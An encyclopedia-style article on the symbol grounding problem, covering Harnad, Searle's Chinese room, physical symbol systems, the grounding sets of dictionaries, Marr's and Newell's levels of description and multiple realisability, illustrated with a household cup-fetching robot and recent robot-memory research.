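# Symbol grounding and the relation between physical realisation and conceptual description in agents

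## Symbols, concepts and physical states in an agent

Symbol grounding is the problem of how the symbols inside a system, such as a computer program, a robot or a brain, come to be about things in the world. It is part of a wider question in philosophy and artificial intelligence about how a description of an agent in physical terms (voltages, light, moving parts) relates to a description of the same agent in terms of what it perceives, remembers and wants. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad raised the problem for programs that manipulate words and formulas. Philosophers have since raised it for neural networks, which compute with long lists of numbers.

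An *artificial agent* is a built system that takes in information, selects actions and affects its surroundings, which may be physical or software. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner and a language model that can run commands on a computer.

### The cup robot

A household robot in a kitchen faces a counter with a white cup on it. Light reflects off the cup onto the robot's camera sensor, where each cell builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light it catches. Circuits turn the charges into patterns of high and low voltage. Transistors on the chip switch, some memory cells change state, and a little later current flows to a motor in the robot's shoulder. An engineer with enough instruments could describe this whole process in these terms without using the word "cup".

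A programmer would instead say that the camera delivers a grid of pixel values, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. A detection routine takes the grid and returns a label and some coordinates. The program writes the record ON(CUP, COUNTER) to memory, and when a request for coffee arrives, the planning routine looks up the record and issues a command to reach. The owner would just say that the robot saw the cup, remembered where it was and went to get it.

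Each of these is a *level of description*, meaning a vocabulary of states and rules that is coarser or finer than others for the same system. Coarse vocabularies leave out detail. *GaussMemory* (2026), which proposes a more geometric robot memory, objects to text memories for this reason, since "the cup is on the counter" does not specify where on the counter the cup is. But leaving out detail is also useful, because a planner can work with one record far more easily than with a million pixel values, and the record stays the same when a passing cloud changes every pixel.

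*MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose memory lists objects, each with an identifier such as drawer_3, a three-dimensional position and a set of properties, such as being locked or containing scissors. An entry stays in the list when the object leaves the camera's view, and newer evidence overwrites older values. In simulated trials with three cabinets, one of them locked, the full system averaged 99% task progress, against 50% for a version that kept only labels and positions. Even the full list was not enough to identify John's cup, because the name on it appeared only in a linked photograph.

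### Basic terms

A *symbol* is a physical token with an arbitrary shape that rules can combine with other tokens and that someone can interpret. In the robot, CUP is a pattern of charges in memory, represented as 01000011 01010101 01010000 in the standard code for text. The pattern does not resemble a cup. If the programmers replaced CUP with G0417 throughout the software, the robot would fetch cups exactly as before.

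CUP names a kind of thing, but a robot also needs names for individuals, such as "cup-22" for one particular cup. Coradeschi and Loutfi, who use this example in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, call creating and maintaining the link between such a name and the sensor data *anchoring*. Their software keeps a record containing the symbol, the latest measurements that the robot attributes to the object, and a current best estimate of the object's properties. They tried it on a robot that patrolled a corridor with a camera and an electronic nose. The record for a garbage can kept the can's smell while the robot updated the can's appearance. When somebody took a can away, its record lost "life" as the robot failed to see the can when it expected to, until the program deleted the record.

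A *concept* is an internal state or ability by which an agent treats many different things as instances of one kind. Harnad separates two abilities. *Discriminating* is judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different. *Identifying* is giving the same response to a whole class of inputs, and so treating them as equivalent in some respect. A robot that can tell a blue mug from a white one discriminates. If it also gives the same response to both mugs and an upside-down espresso cup, but not to bowls, it has a concept of cups, at least in this modest sense. A machine can have a symbol without the matching concept, or the concept without a symbol. Typing the letters CUP into its memory doesn't enable it to sort cups from bowls, while an arm that shapes its grip correctly for every cup may contain no token for cups.

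A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that the agent uses in that role. Philosophers distinguish its *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. In the robot, the vehicle is a set of charges at some address on a chip, and the content is that there is a cup on the counter. The charges don't have the cup's properties, such as its colour. The distinction needs stating because discussions of AI can blur it. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, an essay on the use of the term in AI, finds that a neural network's "features" sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes a property of its input. One object can also have several vehicles at once. For each object, the household agent in *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) stores photographs, the block of space the object fills, a text label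 and a list of numbers computed from image and label.

A representation's content can be wrong even when its vehicle is intact. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (2026) prints a text memory that labels a living room Kitchen, so that the real kitchen becomes kitchen_2, and lists a bed where there is none. A correct entry can also become false over time. In DynaMem, a robot memory that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) covers, the entry for an object that someone has moved stays at the old location until new observations justify removing it.

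### Symbol systems

The best-known theory of intelligence built on such tokens is in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1975 Turing Award lecture by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. They define a *physical symbol system* as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, joined into structures called expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or act in ways that depend on the object. ON(CUP, COUNTER) meets this definition because it lets the robot go and pick up the cup. The system can *interpret* an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out, as FETCH(CUP) does for the robot.

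Newell and Simon's *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", where "general" means the scope of human action. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a broad claim about what kind of thing to look for, and said that their hypothesis could be false. Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) adds that the definition fixes what "symbol" means inside the theory, so it is a further hypothesis that the symbols people use every day are symbols in that sense.

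Harnad drew a stricter definition from Newell and others. In plain words, a symbol system has eight properties:

1. It contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of tokens, never to their meanings.
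5. The rules work by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are simple.
7. Others are strings made up of simpler ones.
8. The whole system, rules included, admits a systematic interpretation, for example as standing for objects and describing how things are.

The robot's planner meets these criteria. Its memory might contain the line "to FETCH(X), find Y such that ON(X, Y), go to Y, grasp X". Replacing CUP with PLATE in an order produces another well-formed order, whose interpretation anyone could predict from its parts. Harnad thinks that weakening the criteria would make "symbolic" a loose metaphor, but he notes Paul Kube's suggestion that the second and third properties are too strong and would exclude some Turing machines, which are abstract mathematical models of computers.

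Harnad uses a thermostat to show why his criteria for a symbol system are strict. The device turns a furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70. An observer may describe it as following that rule, but the rule appears nowhere inside it. Harnad takes from Wittgenstein the distinction between behaving *in accordance with* a rule, as the thermostat does, and explicitly *following* one. A system explicitly follows a rule when it contains the rule as a string of tokens and acts by processing that string, and the string belongs to a larger system whose other strings also have interpretations.

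The cup robot may do both. Suppose its gripper loosens whenever pressure on a fingertip trips a switch, which is a regularity like the thermostat's. Suppose its memory also contains the line "keep full cups upright", which the planner consults before each move. A technician can make that line apply to bowls by changing a word, but the gripper's response is not stored as words that could be edited. Almost anything can be described as following rules, so the fact that such a description fits is weak evidence about what is inside.

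### Vectors in neural networks

Neural networks, on which language models and many current robots run, hold information in another form. A *vector* is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands long, that can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A language model splits text into words and pieces of words, gives each a vector, and transforms the vectors layer by layer to produce a probability for every possible next piece. Training compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the network's *weights*, the stored numbers that control the transformations, to make the correct piece more probable. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that words used in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors, and that a single number in a vector usually has no readable meaning. The information lies in patterns across many numbers. According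 to the "linear representation hypothesis", a high-level concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space. Park, Choe and Veitch aim to make this hypothesis precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory advises distinguishing what the weights store from what the *activations* carry, which are the vectors that pass through the network as it handles a particular input.

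Reading a quantity off a direction means multiplying each entry of the vector *x* by a coefficient, adding up the results and adding a constant, which is written *w·x + b*. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted such sums to the activations of four networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The sums recovered the position of the robot's hand with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. One of the networks received a single image and no measurements from the robot's body, so the position in its activations was not simply copied from its input.

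The network might never use a number, even if that number can be read from its activations. The team therefore also shifted the activations along fitted directions while a robot was working. When the task was to pick up a mug full of coffee, the unaltered robot took it by the handle in 14% of 50 runs and otherwise by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. With the shift, it took the handle in 74% of runs, although nobody had written it a rule about handles.

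The vectors in a language model may not be symbols in the classical sense. Renaming the symbol CUP as G0417 changes nothing, but replacing the vector for "cup" with a random list of numbers would disrupt all later processing, which depends on where that vector lies relative to others. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore deny that these vectors are arbitrary in the way classical symbols typically are. In 1990, Harnad denied that neural networks were symbol systems, on the ground that their patterns do not break down into parts that recombine under a formal syntax (properties 7 and 8). Language models now write fluent sentences and computer programs, so poor performance is no longer a reason to agree with him, but fluent output does not show how the models are organised internally.

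A neural network usually runs as a program on a digital computer, and the program is a symbol system by Harnad's standard even if the network is not. Harnad compares this case to silicon, which a computer can be made of and can also simulate, although silicon and computation have different properties. Whether a capable network supports or undermines Newell and Simon's hypothesis therefore depends partly on whether one takes the program or the network to be the intelligent system.

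### Three separate questions

Three questions arise about the robot. The first, about *implementation*, is what makes the switching of voltages on its chip count as one particular computation, or as any computation at all. The second, about *grounding*, is what makes the symbol CUP, or a vector doing the same job, about cups. The third, about *decoupling*, is how much of the robot's software, concepts and goals could exist apart from this body, this kitchen and the present view of the counter.

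Even if engineers traced every transistor and established that the chip runs the planning program, they would still not know what CUP refers to. (What they would have to show to establish this is disputed.) A living room can be recorded in memory as Kitchen even when the chip works flawlessly. The same planner could run on a desk with no camera, while someone types in the records by hand, and Harnad would hold that the symbols then have meaning only for the typist. For AI as engineering, he writes in a footnote, there is no reason to demand that the symbols have meaning of their own if symbol systems alone deliver the performance that engineers want.

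Establishing what a symbol is about likewise does not settle how it is implemented. For example, the token CUP can be about cups in two robots that have both fetched cups reliably for years, even if one compares outlines with stored templates and the other runs a neural network.

The token can be decoupled from current perception, since the robot can keep the record and use it for a while after turning its back on the counter and losing sight of the cup. It is a separate question whether a machine that had never had a camera could contain a token about cups at all, and adding a body afterwards may not help. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in a 2026 post about their paper that a language model added to a robot to translate requests into motor commands does not become better able to refer merely because another part of the machine moves around. On their account, it matters whether training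 selected the model's internal states for carrying information about the world.

If the robot's entire memory is copied into an identical robot in the house next door, the software runs as well as before, so the computation has moved to new hardware without loss. But the coordinates that led to the cup in the first kitchen lead to a blank wall in the second. The entry might still be about the first cup, or be a false record of the neighbour's kitchen, or no longer be about anything, and the successful transfer of the software does not settle which.

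## The symbol grounding problem

Harnad holds that the desk-bound planner's symbols mean something only to the person who types them. He bases this view on two thought experiments, one by the philosopher John Searle and one of his own.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) starts from a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program prints "no", although this is not stated in the story. It can do this because it has general information about restaurants, which Schank called a script.

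Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which marks to hand out in response to others, identifying them all purely by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the marks he hands back answers, and the rulebook a program. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has everything the program gives a computer, but he still understands none of the story. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the symbols in it have "only a syntax but no semantics".

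Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. He holds that brains think because of their particular causal powers, which some other material might share. A program cannot guarantee those powers, since someone could run the same program on water pipes and valves.

Researchers at Berkeley reply that the man is only one part of a system, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the files of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the files and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system, but he still does not know that the story is about a hamburger. A defender can say that he contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that the second understands Chinese even though the first does not. Searle finds this implausible. He adds that if a program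 with the right input and output were enough for understanding, his stomach might also count as understanding something, since at some level of description it processes information.

This answer has two weaknesses. People are unaware of most of what their brains do when they read a sentence, so the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that nothing in him understands it. And a stomach, unlike the second system, does not answer questions about restaurants. But the Berkeley reply also has a gap, because its only evidence that the second system understands is the fluent answers, and the two sides disagree about whether fluent answers are enough.

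### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad illustrates the problem with a person who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the person looks up is defined by other characters, which have to be looked up in turn, and so on without end. Harnad calls this version of the task difficult. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes in a similar way, but they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world, so they could guess, for instance, that a column of signs recorded quantities of grain.

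In the other version, you have to learn Chinese as your *first* language from the same dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that it is closer to the task facing a program with nothing but symbols. A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, though it has far more than definitions to work with. Both learners have the same information about how Chinese words relate to one another, so the cryptologist must be drawing on something else to succeed.

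Harnad calls a symbol's meaning *parasitic* if the symbol has it only because someone interprets it that way. His standard example is printed words. Meaning is *intrinsic* if it belongs to the system itself, without an outside interpreter. In his view, resemblance does not make meaning intrinsic, because even if the image in a camera looks like a horse, someone still has to interpret it as representing one.

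### The argument in steps

Harnad's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer manipulates symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Manipulating symbols by shape does not by itself give them a meaning for the computer.
3. A pure symbol system contains nothing else that could do so, because each symbol leads only to more symbols.
4. People can nevertheless interpret the symbols systematically.
5. So the meaning of the symbols is parasitic on the meanings in people's heads.

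He then adds a sixth premise, that the meanings in people's heads are intrinsic, and concludes that thinking cannot be just symbol manipulation.

In Premise 1, "shape" means any physical difference that the machine responds to, such as a high or low voltage. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that a processor can execute a program only if it responds to the instructions as meaningful, just as the man in the room understands his English rules. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, replies that a computer follows its program in the way a vending machine follows the rule that coins and a button press produce a can. Programming the computer sets its switches, and from then on each state causes the next. If Haugeland were right, every working computer would already contain meaningful symbols, and someone would have to explain where they came from. The premise seems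 to hold for ordinary digital computers.

The Chinese room supports premise 2, but so does an argument that does not depend on what a man in a room is aware of. Müller points out that a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 can be read as computing the logical "one or the other but not both", or as adding two binary digits and leaving out the carry. Nothing in the switching makes one reading better than the other. In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer extends the point to all formal systems, each of which has many interpretations. Logicians wrote the axioms of first-order arithmetic to describe 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the axioms are also true of structures that differ from the ordinary numbers. He argues that if these axioms cannot determine a unique interpretation, a program for processing Chinese cannot give Chinese words a unique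 meaning.

That shows that form does not determine meaning, though it may still narrow the range of possible meanings. The circuit just described outputs 1 for two of the four possible inputs, while an AND gate outputs 1 for only one, so no relabelling of the voltages will turn the circuit into an AND gate. A large body of text must rule out far more readings than one circuit does. Premise 2 requires only the weaker claim that form leaves more than one reading open.

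Most critics attack **premise 3**, because real computers have keyboards, cameras and motors. Step 5 depends on this premise. Premise 4 is true by Harnad's definition of a symbol system, but if the system has another source of meaning, people's interpretations are not the only one left.

Schweizer rejects the sixth premise. He traces the problem to the 19th-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that minds are characterised by states that are about things, that science cannot explain aboutness in natural terms, and that science therefore cannot explain minds. Most cognitive scientists reject the conclusion but keep the first claim, so they have to explain aboutness in natural terms, and they have been trying without success ever since. Schweizer would give up the first claim instead. On his view, Searle's consciousness of understanding English explains why his words *seem* to him to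 have intrinsic meaning, but does not show that they do. Schweizer thinks the concept of mind needs a revision like that of "atom", a word scientists kept after learning that atoms can be split.

This position leaves only a weak sense of representation, in which a thermostat's metal strip represents the room temperature because it is convenient to describe it that way. The position is consistent, but its implications are hard to accept. If there is no fact about what an internal state is about, there is also no fact about whether someone's belief that there is a cup on the counter is false. Steps 1 to 5 can still hold, but people's symbols then have no more meaning of their own than the computer's.

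### Connecting symbols to the world

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended the view that thinking is computation, held that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad replies that finding the right way is almost the same problem as explaining cognition. If every defining word in the Chinese dictionary were already connected to the right things, we would hardly need the dictionary. He says many symbolists underestimate how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to, because they think of the mind as a self-contained symbol processor that needs only peripheral devices to connect it to the world.

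Searle considers a similar reply from Yale, which puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. He imagines himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes, so for him the camera only adds more symbols. He also seems right that the reply gives up the claim that thinking is *only* symbol manipulation. But his argument again relies on what the man inside knows. A symbol that appears whenever a cup is in front of the camera has a causal link to cups whether or not the man is aware of it.

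The harder difficulty is that there are too many causal links. In Müller's example, any use of the word "gold" has causes that include jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as the metal, and causation alone does not determine which of these the word refers to. Following later work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he argues that the speaker's desire to refer to the metal singles it out. But a desire to refer to gold is already about gold. So Müller offers a dilemma for anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, it must have had some from the start. If it computes over meaningless ones, it has no desires or attention with which to give them meaning, so in either case some meaning has to be inborn.

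The argument depends on the assumption that attaching a symbol to a thing takes an intention. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it need not, because training can select an internal state for carrying information about gold without the system wanting anything beforehand. Harnad also thinks no intention is needed. He proposes that learned detectors of sensory features could connect the names of basic categories to their members. He and Fodor agree that symbols need a connection to the world, but disagree about whether that connection is peripheral to cognition or a large part of it.

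### Cummins's denial

The philosopher Robert Cummins denies that there is a symbol grounding problem. His book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins 1996) has a chapter called "Why There Is No Symbol Grounding Problem". *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (Millikan 2021) sets out and criticises the book's theory, on which a representation is anything *isomorphic* to what it represents. Two things are isomorphic if their parts can be paired so that relations among the parts of one match relations among the parts of the other. On this theory, a street map represents the streets of Chicago because its lines meet where the streets meet, so it needs no interpreter and no causal link to Chicago to have its content.

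Cummins does think we need to explain what a representation is *for* on a given occasion, which he calls its target. He describes a chess program that looks a few moves ahead and needs a grid showing the position a move would lead to. By mistake it builds a grid that matches a different position, a stalemate, and so it rejects the move. The grid correctly represents the stalemate, but the error is that its target was the position the move would lead to. The function of the routine that builds the grid determines the target.

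Millikan objects that isomorphisms are too easy to find. A map matches Chicago only relative to a choice of which marks count as parts, which relations among them count, and how to pair them with the city. If all three choices are free, almost anything matches anything, and the chess grid could represent any position on the board. Millikan answers that the correct pairing is the one that the grid-reading part of the system has evolved or learned to use. This is a good answer, but it makes content depend on how a system uses its representations and how it came to use them that way, a dependence Cummins wanted to avoid.

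Cummins's theory also fits maps and grids much better than words. He says that sentences of human languages are not representations in his sense and have their meanings by convention. The token CUP has no parts arranged like the parts of a cup, and Harnad raised the grounding problem for arbitrary tokens of this kind.

### The dictionary as a graph

A reader must already know some Chinese words to learn the rest from Harnad's dictionary, and there is a smallest number that would be enough. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) calculated this number for four English dictionaries.

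They treated each dictionary as a *directed graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every defining word to the word it defines. They left out words with a mainly grammatical role, such as "if" and "his". Here is a dictionary of six words, with the words that count in capitals:

| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| DRINK | what you do with a LIQUID | LIQUID |
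| LIQUID | what you can DRINK | DRINK |
| HOLD | what you do to a HANDLE | HANDLE |
| HANDLE | what you HOLD while you DRINK | HOLD, DRINK |
| CUP | something with a HANDLE, to DRINK from | HANDLE, DRINK |
| SAUCER | what is under a CUP | CUP |

A reader who knows only DRINK can learn LIQUID but then gets stuck, because HANDLE requires HOLD and HOLD requires HANDLE. If she also knows HOLD, she can learn HANDLE, then CUP, then SAUCER. She needs at least two words to start because the graph contains two separate loops, DRINK–LIQUID and HOLD–HANDLE, and she must already know one word from each. Any such pair works, so there are four smallest sets.

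The same reasoning applies to a dictionary of any size. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call a set of words a *grounding set* if a reader who knows them can learn all the others from definitions, taking them in the right order. A set has this property exactly when it contains at least one word from every loop. If it misses a loop, the reader can learn none of the words on that loop, because each one's definition contains an unknown word from the same loop. If it misses none, the unknown words form no loop. The reader can then go from any unknown word to an unknown word in its definition, and so on. Because the dictionary is finite, this must lead to a word whose definition contains only known words. The reader learns that word and repeats the process until no unknown words are left.

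Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It helps to first delete the words that aren't used in any definition, and to repeat this until no such words remain. In the example, SAUCER goes first, then CUP. What is left is the dictionary's *Kernel*. In real dictionaries, the Kernel contains one large group of words that all lead to one another through definitions, the *Core*, surrounded by many small groups, the *Satellites*. The Core's definitions use no words from outside it, but knowing the Core is not enough to learn everything else, as *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) had already reported. In the example, DRINK and LIQUID form the Core, and a reader who knows both still cannot learn HOLD or HANDLE from the dictionary, because each is defined using the other.

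For the final step, the team used optimisation software to look for the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every loop. There are far too many loops to list in advance, so they added loops to the problem as needed. They also kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, which removed between 36% and 63% of the entries.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
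|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are approximate, though close to the minimum, even after several days of computing. Each of the four sets makes up between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words analysed. For comparison, the editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries, which are for people with a limited English vocabulary, meant to define everything with a list of 2,000 words but did not quite keep to it.

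The smallest grounding sets make up a much larger share of very small dictionaries. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also ran an online game in which a player defines a word, then defines the words in that definition, and continues until every word is defined. The resulting dictionaries averaged 182 words, and their smallest grounding sets averaged 33, or 18%.

### From definitions to meaning

These numbers show how much a learner could gain from definitions, and the advantage is practical. Someone who hears that the striped grey mushrooms are poisonous does not have to find out by eating them. Definitions can even teach words for things that no one could learn about through the senses. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues invent the "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. Anyone who knows the words in that definition can understand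 the term, even though nobody could learn it from examples.

The study calls it "almost certainly false" that a child first learns one minimal set through the senses and then everything else from definitions. According to the study, people probably mix the two all their lives. It claims only that some words must be learned by other means before definitions can be used. A dictionary also has a vast number of minimal sets, so there is no single list of basic words from which the rest of English can be defined.

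The team looked for signs that the central words are learned early. Core words are more frequent in speech and writing than Satellite words, and people learn them younger. Satellite words are in turn more frequent and learned younger than words outside the Kernel. These differences are small, and the age differences shrink considerably after adjusting for word frequency. Concreteness fits this pattern less well. If people learn their first words through the senses, those words should be for things they can see and touch. Satellite words are more concrete than the rest, but Core words, which people learn youngest, are on average no more concrete than words outside the Kernel.

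The figure of 373 also understates what a learner needs. The method treats a definition as an unordered set of words, so CUP in the example becomes DRINK plus HANDLE. The learner must already know grammar and function words to understand how drinking and handles relate to a cup. Definitions are also often imprecise. The study's own rough definition of an apple, "round red fruit", also describes a cherry.

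The calculation would give the same numbers if someone replaced every word in the dictionary with a serial number. It shows how many words must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, but not where that meaning comes from. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume that it comes from sensory and motor experience, but the count would be the same for a reader who was born knowing the 373 words, as Müller's dilemma would allow, or who had looked them up in a bilingual dictionary.

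## Levels of description and realisation

A computer and a clerk with a pencil would find the same four smallest grounding sets in the six-word dictionary, though the two processes have almost nothing physical in common. We can see what they share only by describing them more coarsely, in terms of words and loops rather than transistors or a hand moving across paper. The cup robot also has several such descriptions, and explaining how they relate to its voltages takes some work.

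### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level, the *computational theory*, covers what the register does and why. The register adds prices, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, changing the order of the goods or paying for them in two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr says that these rules define addition, but they do not single out ordinary addition, since addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, also obeys them.

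The second level covers the *representation* and the *algorithm*, the step-by-step procedure. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 or, in binary, as 100101. Decimal makes it easy to spot powers of ten and binary makes it easy to spot powers of two, so a choice of representation makes some information easier to find and the rest harder. The third level is the *hardware*. A child adding columns from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Two programmers used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses.

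For the robot, the computational theory is that it turns camera images into the positions of cups, because the planner needs positions that stay the same when the light changes. At the second level, the programmers have to choose a format for those positions. Positions measured from the robot's shoulder make reaching easy, but the software must recalculate all of them whenever the robot turns. Positions measured from the kitchen walls don't change when the robot turns, but the software must convert them before each reach. The third level is the chip, the camera and the motors.

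Marr calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware affects which algorithms work best. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as gates, so parallel procedures suit brains better. But he thinks that the problem a system has to solve explains more than its material does, and he compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The divisions are also less firm than their fame suggests, since Marr had counted four levels in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*.

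### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers describe computers at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic to programs. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program level, or *symbol level*. At this *knowledge level*, a system is an agent with a body, knowledge and goals. Its one law of behaviour is the *principle of rationality*, under which an agent that knows that an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. The robot's owner uses this principle to predict that the robot will go to the counter, because it knows that the cup is there and has the goal of bringing coffee. The owner can predict this without knowing the format of the record or how the planner searches.

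Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour. Knowledge in this sense is not a data structure. A chess position is finite, but nobody can list in advance every fact about it that might affect a good player's move, such as whether the queen could take a pawn if the bishop moved. Data structures belong to the symbol level, where they and the processes that use them let the agent act as if it had the knowledge.

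Newell's top level differs from Marr's. Marr's computational theory specifies a function, which may be that of a cash register or a single stage of vision, neither of which has goals. Newell's level describes a whole agent, and often does not determine what the agent will do. He illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story of a princess whose lover must open one of two doors. She knows that one hides a tiger and the other her chief rival in beauty, whom he would have to marry, and she signals which to open. We could not work out which door she chose even from a full list of what she knows and wants. Newell also distinguishes several levels below the program, where Marr has only hardware.

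Knowledge-level descriptions can also attribute too much knowledge to an agent. If the robot's memory records that the cup is on the tray and the tray is in the dishwasher, then at this level the robot knows that the cup is in the dishwasher. But if its planner has no rule for combining the two records, it will still search the counter. Newell regards the knowledge level as an approximation and explains such failures at the symbol level. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich applies the distinction to learning. He separates programs that come to know more, as when a robot finds a new cupboard of cups, from programs that only become more efficient, as when it looks up its old records faster.

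If knowledge is defined by what an observer can ascribe, it may seem parasitic on the observer, like the meaning Harnad describes. Newell insists that levels are real, and how well an ascription predicts does not depend on who makes it. But this does not solve the grounding problem, because an observer could also ascribe knowledge of cups to the desk-bound planner and predict its printed commands equally well.

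### Supervenience and multiple realisability

Higher-level facts *supervene* on lower-level facts if there can be no difference in the higher without some difference in the lower. For example, two robots with exactly the same charges and circuits hold the same records. The converse fails, because the same record can be stored in different memory cells. Mathematically, a function maps each lower-level state to one higher-level state, and it may map several lower-level states to the same one. The lower-level facts that determine what a record is *about* may have to include the robot's surroundings, as the example of the memory copied into the robot next door suggests.

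Supervenience means only that the two sets of facts vary together. *Realisation* is the stronger relation in which a system's lower-level states make a higher-level description of it true. A state is *multiply realisable* if physically different states can realise it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Philosophers still dispute what realisation is, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes, the claim that one mental kind has many physical realisers does not depend on how they settle this.

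Putnam used this possibility against the theory that pain is a state of the brain. As Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, points out, the theory needs a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. It needs another for hunger, and so on for every psychological state. One state with different physical correlates in two species would be enough to refute it, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that there was one. He proposed that pain is instead a *functional state*, defined by a table that gives, for every combination of state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of each motor output. The table does not mention any material. Putnam even remarks that a body together with a soul could satisfy it. (He also grants that everything satisfies some such table,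 which becomes a problem for theories of implementation.)

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. Reducing a science's law that *S₁* situations bring about *S₂* situations to physics requires a physical law that *P₁* situations bring about *P₂* situations, and two "bridge laws" pairing *S₁* with *P₁* and *S₂* with *P₂*. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills and cheques. A physical description of every actual and possible form of payment would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics is about the things on such a list.

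Fodor accepts *token physicalism*, on which each particular payment is a physical event, but rejects *type physicalism*, on which the kind "payment" is a physical kind. This position fits the robot well, since each token of CUP is a set of charges, but no single arrangement of matter is common to all possible CUP tokens.

### Shared structure in the realisers

Evidence from brains supports multiple realisability less than Putnam expected. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, argue that the claim looks plausible because people compare psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. If "hunger" can cover both an octopus and a person, an equally broad brain category might cover both. Putnam himself concedes that octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so it is at least possible that evolution arrives at one physical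 basis for pain everywhere.

A well-known experiment on ferrets shows how hard it can be to judge whether something is a case of multiple realisation. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that the function was not quite the same, since these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones. They add that the structure was less different than it first seemed, because the hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro, who apply explicit criteria to such cases, conclude in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* that evidence for multiple realisability is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed.

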